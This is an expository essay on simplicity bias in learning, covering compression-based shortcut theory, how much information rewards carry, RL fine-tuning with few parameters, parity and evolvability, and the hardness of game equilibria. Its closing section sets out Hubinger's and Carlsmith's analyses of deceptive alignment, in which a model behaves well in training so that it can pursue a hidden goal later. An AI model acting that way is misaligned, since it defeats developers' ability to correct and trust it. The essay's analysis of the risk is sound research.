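Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for when networks give up such shortcuts. To send someone the correct labels for N pictures they already have, you could send a rule for predicting the labels, then the bits needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message is the length of the rule plus N times the average number of correction bits per picture. Marty and colleagues predict that a network will learn the rule that minimizes this total.

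Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 correction bits per picture, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and needs only 0.1. With 1,000 pictures, the totals are 600 bits for the shortcut and 1,200 for the better rule. With 10,000 pictures, they are 5,100 and 2,100. The totals are equal at 2,500 pictures, where the better rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but needs 1,000 fewer correction bits.

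Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below or above 5, and it could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark at the edge of the picture. Colour was the easy shortcut. The watermarks were highly informative but hard to use, because the network had to memorise many random patterns.

With more data, networks switched from using colour to using shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another. The switching points predicted by a formula had a correlation of 0.976 with those observed. However, the formula predicts a sudden switch, whereas the real networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while.

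The second switch made the networks less suited to new settings with different watermarks, where only the shape would still be a reliable guide. The networks relied on the shape most when they had a moderate amount of data. More experience can therefore lead an agent to a more complex rule that works only in the surroundings where it learned.

The high correlation is less surprising given how Marty and colleagues measured the length of a rule. They trained networks on data where only one feature was informative, and added up the extra prediction errors the networks made before they learned it. A rule is short in this sense if a network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when both are available, but not that a measure of simplicity unrelated to networks would predict this.

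### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg raises a more general form of this problem. Any prediction method gives some outcomes higher probabilities than others. As with RNA structures, we can always give the more probable outcomes shorter code words, and by that code, the method favours simple outcomes. Saying that a learner has a simplicity bias therefore tells us nothing until we specify the code we use to measure simplicity.

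Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues, who suggest that networks resemble Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs on a universal computer. He accepts that their measurements are interesting and possibly significant, but sees no use in treating the Lempel-Ziv measure as a stand-in for one universal kind of simplicity. Every real learning method works for some kinds of data and fails for others, so in his view we still have to work out which kinds suit neural networks.

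This is a good objection to the comparison with an ideal method, but the measurements are still informative. The Lempel-Ziv measure existed before anyone applied it to these networks, and the results could have been different. An input-output map can be strongly biased without favouring outputs that compress well, as with the random table of +1s and −1s that Dingle and colleagues studied. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found a correlation with a quite different measure, the length of the shortest logical formula for a function.

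Sterkenburg is right, though, that much of the explanation depends on the choice of language. The Lempel-Ziv measure depends on the order in which we list the 128 inputs. If we shuffle the list, the string for tit for tat looks like coin tosses, although the function is the same and random networks produce it just as often. The measure works because the usual order happens to reveal the kinds of regularity that networks are also biased towards. Some rules with short descriptions in English or a programming language, such as parity, are hard for networks to learn, so we can't expect description length in those languages to give the same ranking.

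### How many bits a reward can carry

The networks discussed so far learned from examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries something and gets a reward, a number that rates the result but doesn't indicate what would have been better. Natural selection is similar in this respect, since an organism's number of offspring doesn't indicate which gene to change.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) explains why this makes complicated rules hard to learn. Hutter describes an ideal agent called AIXI, which acts to get the most reward and weights hypotheses by program length, as the agents Meulemans and colleagues describe do. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful for studying how much any agent could learn.

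Suppose an agent has to answer questions according to a rule R with Kolmogorov complexity K(R). If it gets only questions and rewards, everything it learns about R has to come from the rewards, so the rewards must contain about K(R) bits. A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so a 1,000-bit rule takes at least about 1,000 attempts to learn.

It usually takes many more attempts, because most early answers are wrong and another failure provides little information. If one answer in a thousand is right, each reward provides about 0.011 bits on average, so it takes about 88,000 attempts to get 1,000 bits. In the worst case, only one answer is right and nothing indicates how close the others are, so the agent has to try them one by one.

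If the agent also sees examples of questions with their correct answers, it can learn R from them before it gets any reward. The rewards then only have to teach it to answer new questions as the examples do, which takes few bits however complicated R is.

Hutter presents this as an informal argument and doesn't prove how fast AIXI would learn. But the basic limit applies to any learner, because it can't get more information from rewards than they contain. How long learning takes therefore depends on how much the agent still has to learn when the rewards start.

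Language models usually begin reward training in the second situation, because developers first train them to predict large amounts of text, including many questions with their answers. Marty and colleagues suggest that this pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, because the model already contains part of what those rules require.

### Solutions close to the starting model

When a model already knows a lot, there are often many ways to get a high reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reward training tends to find the one that changes the model least. They measure the change by the KL divergence, which for two distributions q and p over possible answers y is

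KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log2(q(y)/p(y)).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, giving one correct answer, A, 40% of the time and another, B, 10% of the time. If we keep only its correct answers and train it to match them, it will give A 80% of the time and B 20%. The KL divergence from the starting model is one bit, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If we instead train the starting model on example answers that are all B, it ends up just as accurate, but about 3.3 bits from where it started.

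The one bit is log2(1/P), where P is the starting model's chance of being right, here 50%. Hledík and colleagues used the same quantity to measure the information that natural selection adds. Reward and natural selection both filter variants that already occur, and neither changes the relative frequencies of successful variants that do equally well.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reward training converges on the closest solution if the rewards are 0 or 1 and other conditions hold. One of these is that any mixture of two possible models is also a possible model. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this, so the experiments are more important.

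The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They used the same questions for both methods and trained dozens of models with different settings. The rewards depended only on success or failure and included no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

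Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task. But the models trained by reward kept nearly all of their ability on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming, while the supervised ones lost much of theirs. The difference was largest in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise both digits and clothes, and then trained it further on digits alone. Any even number was a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd number for an odd one, so there were many ways to answer correctly. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Measures of how far its parameters had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

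Reinforcement learning was not essential for limiting forgetting. Supervised training on the set of correct answers closest to the starting network's own caused even less forgetting than training with rewards. Supervised training on a reward-trained model's answers also did as well as reward training.

Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reward training causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that idea on the chemistry questions. Training the model only on its own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning. Adding another model's wrong answers to supervised training caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. The advantage therefore seems to come from using the model's own answers.

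The theorem is about KL(q‖p), where p is the starting model and q the trained one, but KL(p‖q) was the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments. This weakens the link between the theorem and the experiments, though KL(q‖p) did almost as well in the small network, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger KL divergence causes forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

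### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured more directly how small a useful change can be. A language model consists mainly of large tables of parameters. For each table W, they used

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns in W itself, and P₁ to Pₙ are random tables that never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many tables in the model can share. The method is like adding a few dials, each of which changes the whole model in a fixed way.

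The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and to 95% with 120. Supervised training of the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

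The size of this gain depends on which starting score is used. Morris and colleagues report that the model scored 76% before training, which makes the gain 15 percentage points. But for another experiment, in which they trained the model on harder problems, they list the same untrained model at 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study. Compared with that score, training 13 parameters added only about three points on GSM8K, and the small supervised updates lowered the model's score. The gains on harder tests were larger, as this table from the second experiment shows.

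| Parameters trained by reward | GSM8K | AMC 2023 (competition problems) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from training all of them, although the scores in the first and last rows come from the earlier study.

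Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits. The GSM8K training used 7,500 problems three times each, with four attempts each time, so the model received 90,000 rewards. That is far more than Hutter's limit requires for a change of 208 bits. The same number of rewards could not have taught an untrained network English, arithmetic and how to solve word problems if learning all that takes millions of bits.

Hutter's argument implies that examples carry more information than rewards, and Morris and colleagues think this is why supervised training did worse. A worked answer contains hundreds of words, most of which could have been different, and nothing marks the parts that made it correct. A model that imitates the answer has to store the incidental details too, and 26 bytes are too few to hold them. A reward carries much less information, but all of it concerns success. Examples are therefore more useful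 for building up knowledge, while rewards can be enough to select from knowledge the model already has.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model could already solve the problems and that training had to change only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Its earlier training data may also have included similar problems. They cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who reported that such overlap can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. All the tests were in mathematics, so we don't know whether training so few parameters would be enough for other skills.

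### Description length from a starting point

For an agent that has already learned something, the relevant measure is how many bits it takes to describe a new strategy given the agent as it is now. Computer scientists call this conditional complexity, K(R | M), the length of the shortest program that produces the strategy R given the model M as input. K(R | M) can be tiny even when K(R) is large. Bargaining like an experienced lawyer takes a great deal of knowledge, but a model that has read thousands of negotiations may need only a few bits to start doing it.

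This partly answers Sterkenburg's objection, because the starting model serves as the language. We don't have to choose a universal computer and hope that it suits the agent. But the language now differs between agents. Qwen and Llama both learned from human text, yet the same improvement took about ten times as many parameters in one as in the other.

The KL divergence also indicates how long an agent might take to find a new strategy. A strategy that the starting model follows one time in eight is three bits away and should appear after about eight attempts, while one that it follows one time in a billion is 30 bits away and should take about a billion attempts. As with biomorphs, the agent can reach a distant strategy much faster if partial versions of it also get some reward.

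In the models that Shenfeld and colleagues tested for forgetting, reward training on one task left much of the models' other behaviour unchanged. If a reward-trained model met no strangers in training, the best first guess may therefore be that it will treat them as its starting model would have. That guess requires access to the starting model or its relatives. For an agent whose history we don't know, a strategy that looks simple to us could be many bits away from anything it has ever done.

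## Short rules that evolution and gradient descent fail to find

Some strategies take only a few bits to describe but bring no extra reward until every part is in place, so a search process can't build them gradually. The standard example in computer science is parity.

A parity rule has a list of inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of the listed inputs are 1. In a repeated game, the inputs could be the other player's last n moves. One such rule is "cooperate if the other player cooperated an odd number of times in the second, third and seventh of the last n rounds". Each input is either on the list or off it, so the list takes at most n bits to write down, and the instruction to count the ones adds a short fixed amount.

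### No credit for being nearly right

Suppose there are three inputs, a, b and c, and the correct list contains a and c. This table compares the correct list with two lists that are each wrong about one input.

| Inputs a, b, c | Right list (a, c) | List without c (a) | List with b added (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
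| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both wrong lists give the right output in four of the eight cases, no better than tossing a coin. The list without c fails whenever c is 1, and the list with b added fails whenever b is 1. For any number of inputs, the rules for any two different lists disagree in exactly half of all cases.

With 20 inputs, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible lists. One is always right, and each of the others is right exactly half the time, so a list that is wrong about one input scores the same as a list that is wrong about all 20. Trying lists in random order takes about 524,000 attempts on average to find the right one, and each additional input doubles that number. With 100 inputs, there are about 10^30 lists.

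Other rules of the same length are easy to find, so length isn't what makes this one hard. Monotone conjunctions output 1 only if all the listed inputs are 1. There are just as many of them, and they take just as many bits to write down. If the right list is a, b and c, an empty list, which always outputs 1, is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Adding a reduces the errors to 3/8, adding b reduces them to 1/8, and adding c removes them. Each correct addition reduces the errors, so we can find the list one input at a time.

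### Valiant's model of evolution

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) develops this difference into a theory of what natural selection can produce. In its model, an ideal function gives the best response to every combination of n conditions, and an organism's genome encodes its current function. The organism meets random combinations of conditions. It gains 1 point when its response matches the ideal and loses 1 when it doesn't. Its performance is its average score, so a perfect function scores 1 and a wrong parity rule scores 0.

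In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, each scored on a limited number of experiences. If some variants improve the score by at least a set amount, one of them replaces the current variant. Otherwise, the population keeps the current variant or moves to one with about the same score.

A class of functions is evolvable if this process almost certainly gets as close as we like to any target in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow polynomially with n. The population, the number of generations and the number of experiences can grow like n² or n³ but not like 2^n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

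Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions and disjunctions are evolvable if all combinations of input values are equally common. A monotone disjunction outputs 1 if any of its listed inputs is 1. A mutation can add an input to the list, remove one or swap one for another, so with n inputs there are only about n² possible mutations. Adding a wrong input can even help at first. If the right list is a, b and c, adding d to an empty list reduces the error rate from 7/8 to 1/2, and a later mutation can remove d.

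Parity rules aren't evolvable under the same conditions, however genomes encode functions. The result therefore doesn't depend on a choice of language, as description length does. A genome could make one parity rule easy to reach by having it almost built in, but no genome can do this for all 2^n of them.

Fidalgo and Ye (2025, *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*) found that simulated populations evolved parity with five inputs but not with ten or more. Valiant notes that parity rules may seem biologically unnatural, which he says the theory predicts. But they may also seem unnatural because organisms have little use for them.

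### What a score can reveal

In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when a learner can find its members through correlation queries. In each query, the learner proposes any function and finds out roughly how well that function's outputs match the target's, but it never sees an individual example. Showing that every evolvable class can be learned this way is easy, because an organism's performance is already a correlation of this kind. To prove the converse, Feldman showed how to design an evolutionary process that carries out the learner's queries (Reyzin, 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*).

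A function that is evolvable in theory may still be unable to evolve in nature, because no one designed real organisms' mutations to produce it. The negative results are more informative because they hold however the mutations are designed.

Correlations reveal little about parity. For any function of n inputs with outputs of +1 and −1, the squares of its correlations with the 2^n parity rules add up to 1, so at most 10,000 of those rules can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with it, in either direction. If a learner can't detect correlations below 0.01, each query that returns "about zero" rules out at most 10,000 parity rules. Ruling out all but one could take at least 100 queries with 20 inputs and about 10^26 with 100 inputs.

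Sexual reproduction doesn't remove this limit. Reyzin reports a result by Varun Kanade (2011) that links recombination to making many queries in parallel. Recombination can save generations, but the population still needs far too many queries in total.

Parity is easy for a learner that can compare individual examples. With three inputs a, b and c, if 1, 0, 0 gives 1, then a must be on the list. If 1, 0, 1 gives 0, then c must be on it too, and if 0, 1, 0 gives 0, then b isn't. Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve sets of linear equations, can find the list for any number of inputs. With 20 inputs, it needs about 22 random examples on average.

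An animal that remembers individual experiences could work out a parity rule within its lifetime, even if selection could never build that rule into its genome. But selection would first have to produce the ability to reason like this.

### Why gradient descent gets stuck

Gradient descent has a similar weakness because it usually averages over many examples. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on parity rules, each over a randomly chosen list of inputs. The networks were large enough to represent every such rule, but they learned more slowly as the number of inputs grew. With about 30 inputs, they did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

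The gradient sets the direction of each training step, and it depends on the target only through the target's correlations with functions that the network determines. Any one function correlates noticeably with very few parity rules, so the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance across the possible targets is at most G²/2^n, where G measures how strongly the network's output depends on its parameters.

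With 30 inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is therefore typically no larger than about G/33,000. Random variation between examples would hide it unless we averaged the gradient over roughly a billion examples. Neither a larger network nor a preference for simple functions solves the problem, because the training data don't show which function is right.

The difficulty comes from not knowing which inputs are on the list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if we know every input is on it, we can choose a network design that can learn the rule. Parity is also manageable when the list is short, because there are few possible lists. For example, 100 inputs form only 4,950 pairs.

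The result also depends on averaging. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that a network trained on one example at a time can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, if its starting parameters are set so that training carries out the steps of such an algorithm. When training instead uses averages over all examples, with moderate noise, no network can learn parity efficiently, whatever its starting parameters. So gradient descent can find these rules in principle, but there is no reason to expect it to from an ordinary random start.

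### Training on the steps

A network can learn parity if it also gets feedback on intermediate results. Suppose 32 of 64 inputs are on the list. We can pair up the listed inputs, work out the parity of each pair, and keep combining the results in pairs until one is left. This takes 31 steps, each combining two values. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 inputs from 64, but fewer than 100,000 possible pairs across all 31 steps. A wrong pair still scores no better than chance, but there are few enough pairs to find the right one.

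Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that this kind of feedback can let a neural network learn an otherwise unlearnable problem, in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. During training, the network sees the correct result of each step before it attempts the next. The number of training steps it needs then grows polynomially with the number of inputs.

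Wies and colleagues extend this to every function a computer can work out in polynomial time. With enough feedback on intermediate steps, how hard a rule is to learn therefore depends more on how long it takes to compute than on the length of its description. But someone has to supply that feedback, and for parity they must already know the right list.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for a simple transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. If it gets the correct intermediate results, it can learn parity in one parameter update. It can also learn by building on its own earlier results if it has extra data to check them. Without intermediate feedback, it needs far too many updates. Kim and Suzuki also showed that an earlier negative result of this kind, which Wies and colleagues had stated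 for any small error in the gradient, holds only for certain worst-case errors.

Two 2026 papers support this. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* derives a favourable upper bound on the error of transformers that learn parity over all their inputs with intermediate steps, and a much weaker bound for those that learn it without them. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* reports that a model trained directly on the full task, with a list of 10 inputs, stayed at 50% accuracy. Training on easier versions first helped, but the model learned longer lists only when it could also produce more and more intermediate symbols before answering.

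A network may not need the intermediate steps once it has learned the rule. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes training that begins with the intermediate results for parity and removes them in stages, one for each level of pairs. With 32 inputs on the list, this takes five stages. The final model answers directly, which it could not have learned from the answers alone. A strategy can therefore be easy for an agent to carry out but very hard to find without help.

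Rewards have the same problem as other scores. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a task where a model has to get every parity in a chain right. If it has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on this task, but the model learned when it started with most of a correct solution and had to complete only the end, then saw less of the solution as it improved.

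### Digital organisms

*The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much intermediate steps matter in evolution. The organisms were small computer programs that copied themselves, sometimes with mutations, and competed for computing time. A program could get more time by performing logical operations on numbers.

The most complex operation, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For each pair of bits, this is parity with the output reversed. EQU is easy to describe in English, but the organisms had only one built-in logical instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 only if both bits are 1. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions to move the numbers around.

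| Operations that earned computing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and eight simpler operations | 50 | 23 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more genotypes than the others, so a smaller search can't explain why they failed.

In the populations that evolved EQU, the first organism to perform it differed from its parent by one or two mutations, but it also relied on many earlier ones. Some of these were harmful when they appeared. No particular simpler operation was essential, so evolution can take many routes to a complex function.

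However, the researchers chose which simpler operations to reward and rewarded harder ones more. The experiment shows that useful intermediate steps can make a big difference, but not how often they occur in nature. Valiant suggests that evolution works through a series of targets, each made evolvable by the environment and what earlier stages have produced. On this view, we can't tell whether a strategy is likely to evolve without knowing what the population already has and what its environment rewards.

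### Peaks that take too long to reach

Even if every step is an improvement, there may be too many steps. Consider a genome with three sites, each 0 or 1, and suppose fitness rises along this path:

000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110.

The fittest genotype, 110, differs from 000 at only two sites, but both direct routes go through a genotype less fit than 000. A population that moves only uphill has to take four steps, changing the third site to 1 and later back to 0. The three genotypes off this path are less fit than 000. The longest path of this kind, with no shortcuts between its genotypes, has 50 steps with seven sites and 98 with eight, and its length grows exponentially with the number of sites.

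Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) that very long climbs can also occur on much smoother fitness landscapes. He constructed landscapes that have a single peak and, unlike the example above, no pairs of mutations that are each harmful alone but beneficial together. A population that always takes the most beneficial mutation still needs exponentially many steps to reach the peak.

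One of these landscapes has just 120 sites. Kaznatcheev calculates that a population taking one step per second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach its peak (reported in Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*). That is more than 4 × 10^17 steps, though a genotype with 120 sites can be written in only 120 bits.

Unlike populations searching for a parity rule, these populations keep improving. An observer who saw this steady adaptation might assume that the population was close to the best strategy. If such landscapes are common, we shouldn't treat an agent's long evolutionary history as proof that its strategy is the best available.

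Srivastava and colleagues caution that no one knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, or even exist there. The models also greatly simplify evolution. For example, they assume that a population moves one beneficial mutation at a time, whereas real populations can sometimes cross a short stretch of lower fitness.

### Equilibria that are hard to compute

Game theorists often predict behaviour by assuming that players reach a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, if players can choose strategies at random. But Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding one is computationally hard in general. By then, Chen and Deng had extended the result to two-player games.

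The proof connects equilibria to a problem about paths in a network. The network has 2^n points, too many to list, and a short program gives the points just before and after any point you name. You are given the start of a path, which must end somewhere, and have to find an end. You could follow the path, but it might be exponentially long, like the climbs in Kaznatcheev's landscapes. A fast method for finding equilibria in every game would also solve every problem of this kind, so most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

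Some take this to show that real players won't reach equilibrium either. The computer scientist Kamal Jain argued that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, neither can the market. A computer can simulate learning or natural selection, so if either process always reached an equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast method for finding one. If no fast method exists, then in some games learners and evolving populations must take extremely long to reach an equilibrium or never reach one.

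The usual objection is that the proof concerns only the worst cases. Its games have huge numbers of strategies, and their payoffs encode a difficult computation. Everyday games may be nothing like them. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is trivial to find because defecting is always better. Fast methods also exist for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* (Bárány, Vempala and Vetta, 2007) shows that two-player games with random payoffs usually have an equilibrium that uses only a few strategies, so it is quick to find.

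Repeating a game can also make its equilibria easier to find. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, used the folk theorem's threats of punishment to find equilibria quickly in two-player repeated games. But Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that the problem is hard again with three or more players.

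The worst-case objection therefore holds for small games and for many two-player games. It is weaker for an agent that deals with many others and has many possible strategies. Even an equilibrium that is easy to compute may be hard for evolution to reach, as André argues about patterns that require players to count rounds.

*An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) examines continuous rules that determine how players' strategies change based on their current strategies, and that leave players where they are once they reach an equilibrium. It proves that in some games, no such rule brings the players to an equilibrium from every starting point. This result doesn't depend on how hard equilibria are to compute.

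One of these games has only two players with three strategies each, so its size doesn't explain why it is hard. Its equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all possible strategies, and that space has no hole. A flow that took every starting point to the loop would have to tear the space, which a smooth flow can't do, so at least some starting points must lead elsewhere.

Such games depend on exact ties between payoffs, which may be rare in practice. But Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria, where players can gain only a little by changing strategy. If the limit on this gain is low enough, the result holds for a range of games, including ones without exact ties. It doesn't imply that players usually fail to reach an equilibrium, since most starting points could lead to one.

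Learners can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium in every game. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) studies players who are more likely to switch to a move the more they would have gained by playing it in the past. Over time, the frequencies of their combined moves approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player could do better by always replacing one particular move with another. In the hawk-dove game, for example, the players are in a correlated equilibrium if each fights only when it is north of its opponent. Knowing that play approaches this set lets us predict less than knowing that it approaches a Nash equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium and there are often many others.

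## Predicting an AI system's goals from their simplicity

The best-known attempt to predict an unknown agent's values from simplicity is an argument that training may produce an AI system that only pretends to want what its developers want.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) considers a model that developers have trained until it does what they want in every situation they can devise. The model may behave this way because it shares their goals. But it may instead have an unrelated goal, understand that training would change it if it misbehaved, and behave well so that it can pursue its own goal later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment, and others call it scheming.

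Both models act the same throughout training, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring preferences from behaviour arises again, this time with an agent that has a reason to mislead us. Hubinger concludes that we have to ask which model training is more likely to produce. This is the same kind of question as whether a network classifies digits by colour or shape.

### A short goal and a longer computation

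Hubinger treats a model as having three parts: a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and a goal. If training is hard enough, every successful model needs a good planning procedure and a good picture of the world, including what the developers want. These two parts should take about the same number of bits in every model, so any difference in description length comes from the goal.

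| Kind of model | Goal it stores | Why it behaves well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The intended goal, written out in full | It wants the intended result |
| Corrigibly aligned | A pointer to what the developers want | It wants to do whatever they want |
| Deceptively aligned | Any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins | It expects to get more coins later |

Writing out a complicated goal takes many bits. A pointer to something in the world that specifies the goal takes fewer, but it has to pick out the right thing. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a human. A model could likewise learn to follow whatever one person says or whatever a certain computer records, and each correction makes the pointer longer.

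A deceptively aligned model needs no such corrections because it already has a reason to act, for now, on whatever it learns about the developers' wishes. Its own goal can be the simplest possible long-term goal, so the model's advantage grows with the complexity of the intended goal. If the intended goal is very simple, such as predicting the next word of a text, the advantage may disappear. This is partly why Hubinger guessed that models trained only on prediction would not be deceptive.

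Hubinger measures the problem by how many more bits it takes to specify the honest model than the deceptive one. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, a gap of 10 bits makes the deceptive model about a thousand times as likely as the honest one, and a modest change to training might make up the difference. A gap of 10,000 bits might require a completely different way of training. Hubinger doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

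The deceptive model needs more computation to run, however. It has to work out that doing what the developers want now will get it more coins later, while an honest model can start on the task directly. Hubinger accepts that this counts against deception but thinks the effect is weak, because developers build large models precisely so that they can do more computation. He also cites an experiment on translation networks of different sizes, in which the smallest ones that fitted the training data did worst on new data. He infers that a strong preference for less computation would make models worse at their tasks.

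This evidence is ambiguous because the smallest network also has the fewest parameters, so the experiment counts against one kind of short description as much as against using little computation. A network of a given size usually does the same amount of computation for each step of its output, whatever it is working out. Reasoning about deception would use some of that computation, which the model could otherwise use to do its task better.

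Hubinger also makes the argument for the case where the result depends on the path training takes. Early in training, a model might have a rough goal, such as getting coins in the current game. Once it understands that it is in training, extending this goal into the distant future would immediately improve its performance, because it would then use everything it knows about what the developers want. Making the goal exactly right would instead take many small corrections, each with little benefit. Once the goal has been extended, it no longer affects performance, so training would not correct it.

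This version is about distance from the starting point, which again depends on how we measure it. "Care about coins forever" differs from "care about coins in this game" by only a few words in English, but we don't know whether the change is small in a network's parameters.

### How much would a simple goal save?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and has had standard training on varied, long tasks. He gave simplicity little independent weight in this estimate, partly because people mean different things by the word.

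One meaning of simplicity is the length of a program, in Python for instance, that does what the network does. Carlsmith calls this rewriting simplicity, and it depends on the choice of programming language. Another is parameter simplicity, which is how few of its parameters a network uses for a task. He prefers this notion because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

People also sometimes call a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. If any of a thousand people in a town could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. We can't use it to predict what training will produce, because we would need to know the probabilities first. Sterkenburg raises a similar objection to claims about simplicity bias.

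Carlsmith finds it plausible that training favours parameter simplicity, since a model that uses fewer parameters for one purpose has more left for others that earn reward. He also cites evidence from Mingard and colleagues that random parameters tend to produce simple functions. But he points out that one part of the case for a simplicity bias doesn't apply to goals, namely that the bias helps networks learn because patterns in the world tend to be simple. A simple theory of how planets move can succeed because planets follow simple laws, but unless there are objective moral truths, there is no correct goal for a simple goal to match.

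Even if training favours simple goals, a simpler goal may save only a tiny fraction of a model's parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, so leaving one out would save no more than a millionth of the model. A schemer can't leave out honesty, though, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. It can save only on the extra parameters needed to make a concept its goal.

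Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion), a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a goal with the shortest possible label would save at most about 50 parameters compared with an average one, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters, 50 bits hardly matter in a model with a trillion parameters. But if each extra bit halves a model's probability, as in Levin's theorem, 50 bits make the simpler goal about a quadrillion times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, and nobody has measured how a large model's probability depends on the complexity of its goal.

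On this scale, the drawbacks of scheming matter as much as the simplicity of the schemer's goal. A schemer has to reason about when to play along and when to stop. If encoding this reasoning takes 60 bits that an honest model doesn't need, the schemer is more complex even with the simplest possible goal. Carlsmith thinks such reasoning may need extra parameters as well as extra computation, and he guesses that these drawbacks substantially outweigh the benefit of a simple goal.

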